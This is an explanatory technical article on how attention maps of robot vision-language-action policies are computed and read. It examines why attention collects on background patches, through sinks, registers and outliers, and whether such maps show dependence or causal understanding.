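# Attention on Background Regions in Robot Policies, and Whether Attention Maps Are Evidence of Causal Understanding

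## What does an attention map of a robot policy show?

A robot policy is a learned function that turns observations (camera images, the robot's joint positions, and often a written instruction) into the robot's next actions. Many recent policies are transformers, which represent their input as a list of vectors called tokens. Each token gathers information from the others through a weighted average, and the weights in that average are called attention weights. An attention map shows the weights on the image tokens as a heatmap over the camera image, brighter where the weight is higher.

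Attention maps of robot policies often show much of the weight on walls, tabletops or sky, regions that play no part in the task. How to interpret a map depends on what its numbers measure and how someone turned them into colours. Without knowing both, a reader can't conclude that a robot has learned the wrong thing because its map highlights the background, or the right thing because its map highlights the cup.

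### From camera image to action

Most of the policies in this debate are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks trained first on images and text and then on robot demonstrations so that they output actions. *Look Before Acting* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical VLA into a visual encoder, a large language model and an action decoder, which process a camera image in that order.

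In π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, each camera image is 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each square into one vector, called a patch token. *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran π0 on a two-armed robot with a head camera and two wrist cameras, which makes 768 patch tokens at every step. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so the token for a square of wall may carry information about a cup elsewhere in the image. A heatmap will still show that token's attention weight on the wall.

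The language model takes in the patch and instruction tokens together and updates them all layer by layer. Models differ in which tokens can attend to which. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contrasts π0.5, the successor of π0, with OpenVLA, an open model that uses the Llama language model. In π0.5, image and instruction tokens attend to each other in both directions. In OpenVLA, the patches come first in the sequence and each token can attend only to what precedes it, so the patch tokens receive no information from the instruction.

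A robot policy produces its action at positions called action tokens. OpenVLA predicts discrete action symbols one at a time. π0 starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a sequence of future movements, a method called flow matching. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, predicts such a sequence in a single pass. In Luo and colleagues' baseline policy, the action tokens enter the language model as zero vectors, and a small network converts their final state into motor commands. Those tokens get all their information about the scene through attention, so researchers look at attention to explain the action.

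### The attention formula

Each attention layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices and obtains three vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. With the queries as rows of a matrix Q, the keys as rows of K and the values as rows of V, the layer computes

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = weights · V

Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, one score for each pair of tokens. Each query and key has d entries. Dot products tend to grow with d, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a similar range whatever the size of the model. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum over its row, so all weights are positive and each row sums to 1. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j and vⱼ is the value vector of token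 j. Every transformer layer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called heads, each with different matrices.

Suppose one action token attends to only three patches, with scores of 0 for the cup, 0 for the table and about 1.1 for the wall. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 1 and about 3, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose also that the value vectors for the cup, table and wall have lengths of 5, 1 and 0.1 respectively.

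| Patch | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Table | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wall | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In an invented example, the wall is three times as bright as the cup on a heatmap, but the vector the cup contributes to the action token is almost 17 times as long as the wall's, so the most attended patch contributes least. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring this length, the norm of the weighted vector, because an analysis of weights alone ignores the vector that each weight multiplies. A similar pattern occurs in real models with attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much attention whatever the input, often while contributing little.

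Lengths are a better measure of influence than weights, but still an imperfect one. The contributions add up as vectors, so two long ones that point in opposite directions cancel. A long contribution may also point in a direction that has no effect on any later layer.

### How the heatmap comes about

An 18-layer model with 32 action tokens has 576 rows of attention weights per head at each pass, and a heatmap reduces them to one number per image patch. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the full procedure for their own policy in *Copper-Policy*. They average the weights from one attention block over heads and attending tokens, split the result by camera and arrange it on the patch grid. They then enlarge the grid to the image size by smooth interpolation, optionally blur it, stretch the values to the full colour range and overlay the colours on the image. The map's soft contours come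 from the interpolation and blur, since the underlying data have only one value per patch. Nearly every step involves a choice that can move the bright spots.

The most consequential choice in drawing an attention map is which tokens the attention comes from. *VL-InterpreT* (2022), an early visualization tool for models of images and text, drew separate heatmaps for words and image patches. For one selected patch of a plant, the word "plants" stood out in the heatmap of attention from words, and most regions containing plants stood out in the heatmap of attention from other image patches. In a robot policy, the attention can come from the action tokens, the instruction tokens, or the patches inside the vision encoder.

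If a vision encoder receives only the image, its attention map cannot depend on the instruction. For the same image, the map is identical for "pick up the cup" and "pick up the plate", so high attention on the wall gives no information about how the policy handles its assigned task. In some policies, an early stage also receives the instruction. The block that Feng and colleagues visualize uses the instruction when compressing image features, so its map can change with the task.

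Luo and colleagues compared attention maps by using each one to choose which patch tokens to keep from a second vision encoder they had added to their policy. On four simulated tasks with 50 trials each, the policy without the added encoder succeeded in 65.5% of trials. The success rate was also 65.5% when the map came from the added encoder's own summary token, but it rose to 84% with attention from instruction tokens and 88% with attention from action tokens. They attribute the lower score for instruction tokens to the fact that these tokens pick out the named object but do not reliably cover the robot arm and the place where arm and object meet. With 200 trials per figure, the difference between 84% and 88% could be due to chance, but both are too far above 65.5% for chance to explain. The experiment measures how useful the maps are for deciding which tokens to discard, and it does not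 show what the original policy used.

Zhou and colleagues mapped the attention of instruction tokens to test whether it follows the instruction. They left a table of red and yellow bowls unchanged and switched the command from one colour to the other. For plain π0, the two maps differed by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.047, where 0 means identical distributions and the maximum is 0.69 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm. The divergence was 0.117 for a version that had learned from human gaze, with a crosshair drawn on the image where a person would look. Part of the larger difference may come from the crosshair, because the program that places it also uses the instruction.

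A map of attention from action tokens to image patches shows only the direct route from image to action. Shi and colleagues blocked that route in OpenVLA while the model generated its actions, and average success over four suites of simulated household tasks fell from 70.5% to 23.4%. With the direct route blocked, image information could reach the action only through prompt tokens that had received it earlier, and no action-to-image map shows that indirect route. The same block in π0.5 cut success from 96.9% to 1.0%, so the direct route is nearly indispensable in that model.

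Attention rollout includes indirect routes by multiplying the attention-weight matrices of successive layers. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) applies it to all 18 layers of the part of a VLA that generates actions. It averages the weights over heads and over three of the refinement steps, then adds the identity matrix at each layer to represent what a token keeps of its own content. It leaves out register tokens, which are extra tokens without image content, because they have no fixed place on the image grid. Because rollout uses only attention weights, the wall in the three-patch example would still rank first.

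Attention maps also differ between layers. In π0, Zhou and colleagues found that attention was close to uniform in the early layers, while layers from the 14th onward collapsed onto attention sinks and gave maps that were sharp but unrelated to the content of the scene. They therefore averaged layers 8 to 13. In their pruning experiment, Luo and colleagues got 85% success with the map from the 4th layer, 69% with the 8th, 82.5% with the 12th and 87.5% with the 16th. This irregular variation is a reason not to draw conclusions from a single layer. They also report that shallow layers of π0 concentrate on the object and the arm, which seems to conflict with the uniform early layers Zhou and colleagues found, but the two teams measured different things. Luo and colleagues introduce their layer-by-layer heatmaps as attention maps but computed them with Grad-CAM, which scores patches by the gradient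 of the predicted action, whereas Zhou and colleagues plotted raw attention weights from instruction tokens.

An attention map depends on how the heads are combined. Suppose one of eight heads gives the cup 0.4, the other seven give it nothing, and all eight give a patch of wall 0.1. Averaging the heads gives the cup 0.05 and the wall 0.1, so the map highlights the background. Taking the maximum gives the cup 0.4 and the wall 0.1, so the map highlights the object. Averaging is the usual practice, and *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2024) offers some support for it, reporting that single heads and layers located objects worse and less stably than the mean over all of them. However, it also reports that a few heads in the intermediate layers respond more strongly to the object than the rest. Averaging dilutes the response of those heads.

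Even attention maps computed the same way can look very different when the encoder changes. *VAT* (2025), a policy that runs its action tokens through the layers of a vision encoder, averages attention over heads and action tokens separately for each layer. With SigLIP 2 as the encoder, the maps focus and then disperse, while with DINOv2 the attention concentrates on the background. High attention on the background may therefore reflect the pretrained encoder at least as much as anything the policy learned about its task.

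The last step is to set the colour scale. A common formula, which *MINT* (2025) writes out, is A′ = (A − min A) / (max A − min A), applied to each image separately. With 256 patches, an even spread gives each patch about 0.0039. A map whose values run from 0.0038 to 0.0040 and a map with a peak of 0.3 are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so both show a patch in the brightest colour. The formula also hides how much attention the image received in total. If a token gives 95% of its weight to text and 5% to the image, the image still gets the full range of colours. Feng and colleagues rescale each camera view separately, so a bright patch in the wrist view need not have more weight than a dim one in the front view. The 2024 work on visual grounding makes a different correction by subtracting the average map over the whole output, which dims any patch that is bright at every step.

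### Three claims that a map may have to carry

A caption such as "the policy looks at the wall" can mean that attention weight went to the wall, that the action depended on the wall, or that the policy has misunderstood its task. An attention map shows the first directly but is much weaker evidence for the other two.

An attention map is direct evidence of where the attention weight falls, provided that the caption states which tokens, layers and heads the map covers and how its colours are scaled. For example, a map can establish that a tenth of the instruction tokens' attention to the image, averaged over layers 8 to 13, went to the cup.

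A policy depends on a region if changing that region would change its action. Attention weights recorded in a single pass cannot show this, because nothing has been changed. The wall with weight 0.6 might make no difference to the movement, while a cup that is dark on the map might determine it, through a large value vector or by way of the prompt tokens. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, such as an occlusion test, which covers or removes the region and measures the change in the action. Published work does not always separate attention from dependence. *ATA* (2026) averages one token's attention over the heads of one layer, treats the bright regions as relevant and masks the rest of the camera image. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) is more careful and calls its action-to-image maps "qualitative probes rather than causal attributions", but it still cites them, alongside an ablation, as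 a sign that training shifted the visual evidence the policy uses. Shi and colleagues treat attention maps, blocking experiments and behaviour in altered scenes as separate kinds of evidence.

Causal understanding, in the sense that matters for a robot, requires a policy to depend on the features that determine the right action and to keep acting correctly when other features change. Suppose that in every demonstration the cup stood just left of a red mat. A policy that aims left of the mat will succeed in familiar scenes, and covering the mat will change its action, which shows that it depends on the mat. But it will miss the cup if someone moves only the mat, so dependence on a feature isn't enough for causal understanding. A policy that depends on the cup itself will pass that test but can still fail another by reaching for the cup when the instruction names the plate.

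## How much attention falls on the background?

Papers on robot policies disagree about how much attention falls on the background. Some report that training on robot data leaves a model's attention scattered over walls and unrelated objects, while others show it concentrated on the gripper and the grasped object. Several of these papers rely on a few heatmaps and report no numbers. Even a number can be misleading, because the background usually fills most of the image.

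### Measures and base rates

To measure background attention, researchers need a mask, which is a list of the patches that show something relevant to the task. Simulators make this easy, since the program knows which object each pixel belongs to. Let M be the set of task patches and Aⱼ the attention weight on patch j, averaged over the attending tokens. Shi and colleagues use three scores:

Mass(M) = (sum of Aⱼ over the patches in M) / (sum of Aⱼ over all patches)

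IoU₉₀(M) = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Hit(M) = 1 if the patch with the highest weight is in M, and 0 otherwise

Mass is the share of the image's attention that falls on task patches, so the background share is 1 − Mass(M). Both shares exclude attention on text tokens. In the second formula, H is the tenth of patches with the highest attention weights. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of patches in both H and M divided by the number in at least one of them. Hit depends only on the patch with the most attention, and its average over many frames is the fraction of frames in which that patch is a task patch.

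None of these scores means much without the value that a map with no preference would get. Take an image of 256 patches in which the robot and the objects cover 46 and the background covers 210. Perfectly uniform attention puts 210/256, or 82%, on the background. A map with 70% on the background may sound like a policy preoccupied with the scenery, but each task patch gets 0.30/46 = 0.0065 and each background patch 0.70/210 = 0.0033. The policy gives a task patch about twice the weight of a background patch. If m is the mass on the task region and a is the fraction of the image that the region covers, the ratio is

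(weight per task patch) / (weight per background patch) = [m / (1 − m)] × [(1 − a) / a]

A ratio of 1 means no preference. In a close-up from a wrist camera where the task region filled half the image, the same 70% would give a ratio of 0.43, and the policy would favour the background.

IoU₉₀ also has a base rate, as well as a ceiling. The top tenth of 256 patches is 26 patches, and the task region in the example has 46, so a map whose brightest patches all lie on the task region scores 26/46 = 0.57. A random map scores about 0.07. An IoU₉₀ of 0.20 means that 12 of the 26 brightest patches lie on the task region, more than twice the roughly 5 expected by chance. The chance rate for Hit is 18%.

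The scores can conflict on a single map. If one patch of wall gets 20% of the attention and the other 80% is spread evenly over the 46 task patches, Mass is 0.80 and Hit is 0.

### Reports of stray attention

Much of the evidence that robot policies attend to irrelevant regions comes from *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025), which argues that ordinary fine-tuning on robot actions damages what a model learned from images and text. The paper compares attention maps from the middle layers (14 to 24) of OpenVLA with those of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. Both models received a picture and a question of the form "Do you see baguette?". Qwen2.5-VL's attention was concentrated on the object in question, while OpenVLA's was diffuse and often spread into the background or settled on the wrong object.

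The evidence consists of example maps without any of the scores above, so it doesn't show what share of attention falls on the background. OpenVLA was also built from a different vision-language model, PrismaticVLM, for which Kachaev and colleagues show no attention maps. OpenVLA's diffuse maps may therefore come from PrismaticVLM and not from robot training. In addition, OpenVLA learned to output actions, and its attention while it processes a question about a baguette may differ from its attention while it controls an arm. Shi and colleagues give a similar warning about tests that ask a VLA to say in words where things are, because a poor result may only mean that the model has lost the output format.

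The paper has firmer evidence that OpenVLA lost knowledge, though it comes from a simulated test that did not measure attention to the background. The test used boards showing various symbols. For weather icons, PrismaticVLM identified and located the right board 62% of the time, while OpenVLA put a carrot on the right board 32% of the time. For traffic signs the figures were 48% and 29%, and for colours both models scored 69%. Answering a question and placing a carrot are different tests, although Kachaev and colleagues kept the movement easy to limit the effect of this difference.

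Their remedy adds a training term that keeps OpenVLA's patch features in the middle layers close to those of a separate, frozen vision model. The attention maps became sharper, and average success rose in all three kinds of unfamiliar conditions, from 53% to 61% for new objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% for changed textures and image noise, and from 33% to 39% for changed positions. These gains are similar, whereas a policy that improved mainly by ignoring the background should have gained most with changed textures and noise. Better visual features could explain both the sharper maps and the higher success rates.

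Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, also write that imitation-trained models may attend to background distractors, but they take this from earlier work. Their own policies are convolutional networks, which have no attention weights at all. "Attention" there refers to the strength of activation in the last convolutional feature map. The method has a vision-language model pick out the important objects in each demonstration, and then penalizes activation elsewhere through a second term in the training loss:

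loss = imitation loss + λ ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖

Here g is a map with values near 1 around the important objects and near 0 elsewhere, ψ is the feature map, ⊙ is position-by-position multiplication, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Gong and colleagues trained a robot arm on 100 demonstrations per task, once in a plain scene and once with irrelevant objects placed in the background as distractors, and measured its success in 10 trials of each.

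| Task | Plain imitation | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Lift carrot, distractors | 1/10 | 7/10 |
| Pull pot | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| Pull pot, distractors | 0/10 | 6/10 |

Plain imitation fell from 7 successes in 20 to 1 in 20 when the distractors were present, while the policy with the penalty fell from 15 to 13. The numbers are small, but they suggest that background objects can spoil what a policy learns. They measure behaviour, though, and don't measure how much activation, let alone attention, the background received. The penalty also more than doubled success in scenes without planted distractors, so it must do more than help the policy resist them.

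### Measured shares in π0.5 and OpenVLA

Shi and colleagues measured shares of attention in fine-tuned versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, most with two subgoals. They recorded attention from the action tokens to the image patches at every step, and defined the task region as the robot and the target objects. They also split each run into halves as a rough stand-in for the two subgoals.

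| Policy | Part of run | Mass, robot and objects | IoU₉₀, objects only | IoU₉₀, robot and objects | Hit, robot and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | First half | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| OpenVLA | Second half | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| OpenVLA | Whole | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| π0.5 | First half | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| π0.5 | Second half | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
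| π0.5 | Whole | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

Over whole runs, the background thus received 41% of the image attention in OpenVLA and 37% in π0.5. (The figures for whole runs often lie outside the range of the two halves, which a plain average could not do, so the masks or the weighting probably differ.)

Whether 41% is a lot depends on how much of the image the masks cover. The table doesn't include this, but the overlap scores allow a rough estimate. When a mask covers more than a tenth of the image, IoU₉₀ cannot exceed 0.1 divided by the fraction covered, so averages around 0.2 suggest that the robot and objects typically filled no more than about half the image. If attention were uniform, at most about half of it would then fall on them, and in both policies the share was higher. If they filled 30% of the image, a task patch received on average about 3.3 times the weight of a background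 patch in OpenVLA and 4 times in π0.5.

π0.5 puts a smaller share of its attention on the background than OpenVLA does, but its brightest patch lies in the background in 37% of steps, compared with 4% for OpenVLA. Judging the two policies only by the brightest patch on the heatmap would therefore suggest that π0.5 attends more to the background.

For both models, the overlap is higher with the robot and objects together than with the objects alone. Shi and colleagues infer that attention goes to the whole area where robot and object interact. That may be so, but part of the difference comes from the size of the mask, since a bigger mask also raises the score of a random map, from about 0.03 for a mask covering 5% of the image to about 0.08 for one covering 30%.

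They also report that attention shifts as the task progresses. In "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", π0.5's attention moves from the stove to the pot. This could mean that the policy tracks its subgoals, or merely that its attention follows the gripper, which also moves from the stove to the pot.

### Masking and rewording in the same study

The same study tested whether the regions mattered by editing the camera images while the policies ran. It averaged success over four task suites, including LIBERO-10. Painting over the target objects in the background colour cut success by 76 percentage points for π0.5, 48 for OpenVLA and 60 for OpenVLA-OFT. Painting out the whole robot cut OpenVLA's success by 69 points, more than removing the target did, but cut OpenVLA-OFT's by only 18.

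Filling the background with black lowered scores by 25 points for π0.5, 30 for OpenVLA and 27 for OpenVLA-OFT, while replacing it with a coarse mosaic lowered them by only 8, 3 and 5. Solid black removes the room's layout and rough colours, which a mosaic keeps, and it also produces an image unlike anything in training, so the larger drop reflects both lost information and unfamiliarity. A background attention share of around 40% therefore doesn't determine how much scores fall when the background is edited.

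Shi and colleagues then reworded the instructions to name different objects. They do not name the policy alongside these results, but the scores before editing resemble the π0.5 results elsewhere in the paper.

| Object in the original instruction | Replacement | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | Ketchup | 55% | 60% |
| Butter | Milk | 100% | 90% |
| Moka pot | Frying pan | 75% | 30% |
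| Black bowl | White bottle | 90% | 30% |
| White mug; yellow and white mug | Red coffee mug; yellow coffee mug | 80% | 70% |
| Book | Mug | 90% | 30% |
| White mug | Red mug | 75% | 100% |

They take a high score after an edit to mean that the policy carried on with its original task, which assumes that the simulator still checked for the original goal. On that reading, the policy largely ignored four of the seven edits. All scores are multiples of five, so there were perhaps 20 trials per instruction, in which case a change of 5 or 10 points is only one or two trials. The three large drops show that the wording has an effect, but not that the robot went for the new object, because a robot that hesitates also fails the original task.

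Another of their experiments suggests that the instruction affects the action mainly by changing the image tokens before the action tokens attend to them. When they stopped π0.5's action tokens from attending to the instruction, average success over the four suites fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. When they instead blocked the exchange between image tokens and instruction tokens, it fell to 40.0%.

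Because π0.5 seems to ignore many changes of wording, its low background share is weak evidence that it follows instructions.

### Clean maps and the claim of robustness

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present maps in *WorldGuide* that show hardly any attention on the background. They train a VLA with help from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Their world model learned from both failed and successful attempts. The maps show attention from action tokens to image patches in simulated kitchens, a study and a dozen two-armed tasks. Grippers, handles, bowls and buttons are bright, while wall tiles and countertops are dark. They say this demonstrates "strong immunity to visual distractor noise".

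The way the maps are drawn undermines this. At least one set colours only the top 3–10% of attention mass and leaves the rest blank, so the background could hold 85% of the attention and the picture would look the same, as long as the few highest patches lay on the gripper. The paper doesn't report how much attention falls on the background. It also has no matching maps from the policy before the world model guided its training, so the maps can't show that the method changed anything.

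The maps also don't show whether the policy is immune to background changes, since testing that would require changing the background. The paper's closest test is a benchmark with a clean version and a randomized version, which varies the clutter, lighting, backgrounds, object arrangements and wording. The full method succeeded in 85.7% of clean trials and 86.1% of randomized ones, compared with 80.1% and 80.2% for the base policy. Neither policy did worse under randomization, so the method improved overall performance without making the policy measurably less sensitive to its surroundings. The base policy's robustness may come from its training data or its pretrained vision-language model, and it is unknown whether its attention maps look equally clean.

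### Where the disagreement comes from

The studies measured different things, so they contradict each other less than their captions suggest. Kachaev and colleagues visualized attention during a question about an object, while Shi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues recorded attention from action tokens. Luo and colleagues found that attention from instruction tokens doesn't reliably cover the robot arm, whereas action tokens can be expected to attend to it. OpenVLA could easily produce a scattered map for the word "baguette" and then, for an action token, a map whose brightest patch is on the robot or a target object, as it was in 96% of steps on LIBERO-10.

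Comparing π0 and OpenVLA at the same layer number would also mean comparing different stages of processing. The 14th layer is near the end of π0, where Zhou and colleagues found that attention collapses onto sinks. OpenVLA has more layers, and Kachaev and colleagues count its 14th among the middle layers and find the most meaningful maps from there on.

The two accounts seem to disagree about the effect of fine-tuning, but they make different comparisons. Kachaev and colleagues blame fine-tuning for diffuse attention after comparing a fine-tuned OpenVLA with a general vision-language model that was never trained on robot data. Shi and colleagues compare a policy before and after fine-tuning on the tasks in question, and show example maps in which action attention moves away from the background and towards the robot and objects. Training on robot data might scatter attention at first, and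 further training on a particular set of scenes might then concentrate it again. Testing this would require following one model through all the stages with one measure, which none of these studies did.

The share of attention on the background also depends on how background is defined. Shi and colleagues count everything outside the robot and target objects, so an unrelated mug on the table is background. Kachaev and colleagues mention distractor objects separately. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) describe a system that learns by trial and error in simulation and separates moving objects from a fixed background. They expect that background to include the agent's own body. Suppose that 30 of the 46 task patches in the earlier example show the robot arm. If those patches count as background, the background covers 240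 of the 256 patches, and uniform attention puts 94% there instead of 82%. OpenVLA almost stops working when the robot disappears from view, so this definition would class some of its most important patches as background.

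## Why does attention collect on background patches?

Researchers have traced attention on background patches to at least four causes. Some patches act as attention sinks. Others hold information about the whole image. A policy may also spread attention thinly over hundreds of patches while taking most of its information from elsewhere, or it may have learned from demonstrations in which the background predicted the action. These causes can occur together, and only some of them make a policy fail when its surroundings change.

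### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so an attention head has to distribute its full weight among the tokens even when none of them matches its query. During training, one token can develop a key that scores high for almost any query and a value vector close to zero. The head can then put most of its weight on that token and add almost nothing to the output.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after studying language models on long texts. To save memory, they let the model Llama-2-13B keep only the 1,024 most recent tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158. It fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.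 Xiao and colleagues explain that tokens in these models can attend only to earlier ones, so the first tokens are available to nearly all the others.

The experiment also shows that a token can be essential to a model even if it has no meaning. If a sink holds 90% of a head's attention weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by ten, so the later layers receive input unlike anything in training.

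*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found sinks among the image tokens of models that answer questions about pictures. In one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain patches drew high attention from every word of the text. These patches' internal vectors had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the start token, the best-known sink in language models. Blocking the text tokens' attention to these patches hardly changed the model's scores, while blocking attention to the same number of random patches lowered the scores considerably. Losing the sink patches may have done less harm than losing Llama's first tokens because the start token was still there to absorb the attention.

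Most of these sinks are in the background, but so are most patches. In the Pascal-VOC photographs, 90.5% of sink patches were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all patches. In MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. A background patch was therefore about twice as likely as an object patch to be a sink in Pascal-VOC, and 1.6 times as likely in MS-COCO.

Kang and colleagues also moved 60% of the attention on sinks to other image patches. Doing this only in heads that already concentrated on relevant patches raised scores slightly, from 62.0 to 63.5 on one question-answering test. When they did it in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers.

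In π0.5, the clearest sink is the start token, not an image patch. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from the action tokens in one version of the model and found that the start token received more than either the image or the instruction in 12 of 18 layers. In the most extreme layer, the start token received 78% of the attention, the instruction 11% and the whole image 1.2%. The start token's value vector in that layer had a length of 0.73, compared with a median of 12.5 for image tokens.

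Zheng and colleagues then tested what the start token contributes. Replacing its value vector with one from a different scene changed the predicted actions by a median of 0.003 in the model's normalized units, while setting the vector to zero changed them by 0.238. The policy thus uses the token as a nearly constant offset, which carries almost no information about the current scene.

That offset may even hurt performance. Setting it to zero raised the number of successes from 107 to 140 out of 250 simulated trials, and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points in a second run. Zheng and colleagues don't settle why, and they claim the gain only for this version of the model.

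The same study shows that a token can attract high attention because of its position and still pass on a good deal of content, so high attention alone isn't enough to identify a sink. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) had found high attention on the first and last tokens of the action sequence and called them "radial action sinks". Zheng and colleagues traced the excess attention to rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the sequence. When they removed the rotation in the first layer, the excess there disappeared. But the two tokens' value vectors were about as long as those of other action tokens, and the two tokens contributed more than average to the output.

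If a bright background patch in an attention map is a sink, it should stay bright when the instruction changes, and replacing its value vector with one from another scene should barely change the action. Staying bright isn't sufficient evidence of a sink, because a patch that stores a summary of the image may also receive attention from every token.

### Global information in background patches

A patch of plain wall resembles its neighbours, so a vision encoder loses little by overwriting that patch's token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) argues that large encoders reuse such tokens to store information about the whole image.

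"Vision Transformers Need Registers" begins with bright specks in the attention maps of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels. About 2% of its patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appeared around the 15th of 40 layers, only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training. They tended to lie on patches that looked like their neighbours, often in uniform background.

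Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to read information out of single tokens.

| Task, from one token | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| Name the patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Classify the image, aircraft types | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Classify the image, car types | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| Classify the image, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The outlier tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches but held far more about the whole image than other tokens did, though this advantage was small on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. A bright spot on the wall in such an encoder's attention map may therefore mark a token that holds information about the aircraft in front of the wall.

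Adding a few register tokens that the model can use for storage to the input during training removed the outliers from the patches in all three kinds of encoder tested. With DINOv2, a method that locates objects from the encoder's features then found 55.4% of the objects in one photograph collection, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, the same method got slightly worse, falling from 38.8% to 37.1%.

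*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed only part of this account. In the largest DINOv2 model, outliers were about 2.5 times as likely as other patches to lie in areas with little detail. But outliers also appeared in small models, and some patches in the second-largest DINOv2 model had very high attention without having unusually long vectors. So a bright patch in an attention map is not necessarily one of the outliers that Darcet and colleagues described.

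In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in an OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in the small network after the sixth attention layer. By copying these neurons' activity to other positions, they could place the outliers anywhere in the image, and the bright spots in the attention map moved with them. Moving the outliers to an extra, untrained token outside the image left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%, while switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20%.

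The model therefore depends on the outliers, but they don't have to be on any particular patch. Jiang and colleagues report that a bias built into the attention layers can replace them, which suggests that part of their role is to provide a constant, like the start token in π0.5, rather than information about the image. The same token may thus serve as both a sink and storage. Replacing its contents with those of the same token from another image would distinguish the two roles, because the swap would change a summary of the scene but not a constant.

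Researchers have since designed models to carry information in registers. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a vision model that processes several images together, uses registers to exchange information between images and keeps the registers for later tasks instead of discarding them.

### Registers and sinks in robot policies

The best-documented case in a robot policy comes from an entry to the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which a simulated robot does 100 household tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy, which is built on π0.5. To understand its failures, the team overlaid the action tokens' attention on all three camera images at every step. The same few patches received high attention in every camera, frame and episode. Attention maps averaged over different episodes had a correlation of 0.97.

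The bright cells in the attention maps were traced to the position embeddings of SigLIP, the pretrained vision encoder in π0.5. These are learned vectors that the encoder adds to the patches, one for each position on the grid. One had a length of 313, while the average was 22. The 12 brightest cells received 31.9% of all attention on the images. Under uniform attention they would have received 1.6%, or 4.7% if the same 12 positions are counted in all three cameras.

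Larchenko and colleagues describe these cells as "content-free" places for attention to collect. The bright cells stayed in the same positions as the scene changed, which rules out the idea that the policy singled out a particular wall or table. It doesn't prove that the tokens were empty, because an encoder could store a summary of each new image in the same place. The team didn't report a test that swapped the tokens' contents between scenes.

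To relieve the patches, they added places for the excess attention at four levels:

- eight register tokens per camera in the vision encoder
- eight "scratch" tokens in the language model, also without image content
- four scratch tokens in the part that generates actions
- a learned sink in every attention layer of the language model and the action generator, with its own value vector

The new registers did not replace the bright cells on their own. Early in the main training run, those cells were unchanged and the registers had barely moved from their starting values. This differs from Darcet and colleagues' results, but their encoders had registers from the beginning of training, whereas this policy started with an encoder that had already developed outliers.

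Larchenko and colleagues therefore edited the weights partway through training. They copied the brightest cells' position embeddings into the registers and replaced each of those cells' embeddings with the average of its neighbours' embeddings. The training loss rose, then recovered within a few hundred steps. After that, the attention maps followed objects and grippers.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the edit. The published maps from before and after the edit show different tasks and use different colour scales, and the policy kept training in between. The team did not compare the policy with and without the new tokens, chose how many to add fairly arbitrarily, and say they have no evidence that the changes raised success. The maps became easier to use for debugging, but the policy may have handled objects just as well when its attention seemed to be on the edge of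 the image.

The finding may also explain why, in the study by Shi and colleagues, π0.5's brightest patch lay in the background much more often than OpenVLA's. If those patches kept the same grid positions from frame to frame, SigLIP's position embeddings would be a likely cause.

*RetoVLA* (Koo, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adds two register tokens to SmolVLA, a small VLA, and uses them to inform the action. An attention layer fills the registers with a summary of the image patches, and the part of the policy that generates actions can attend to them alongside the ordinary tokens. A learned gate controls how much weight the registers get.

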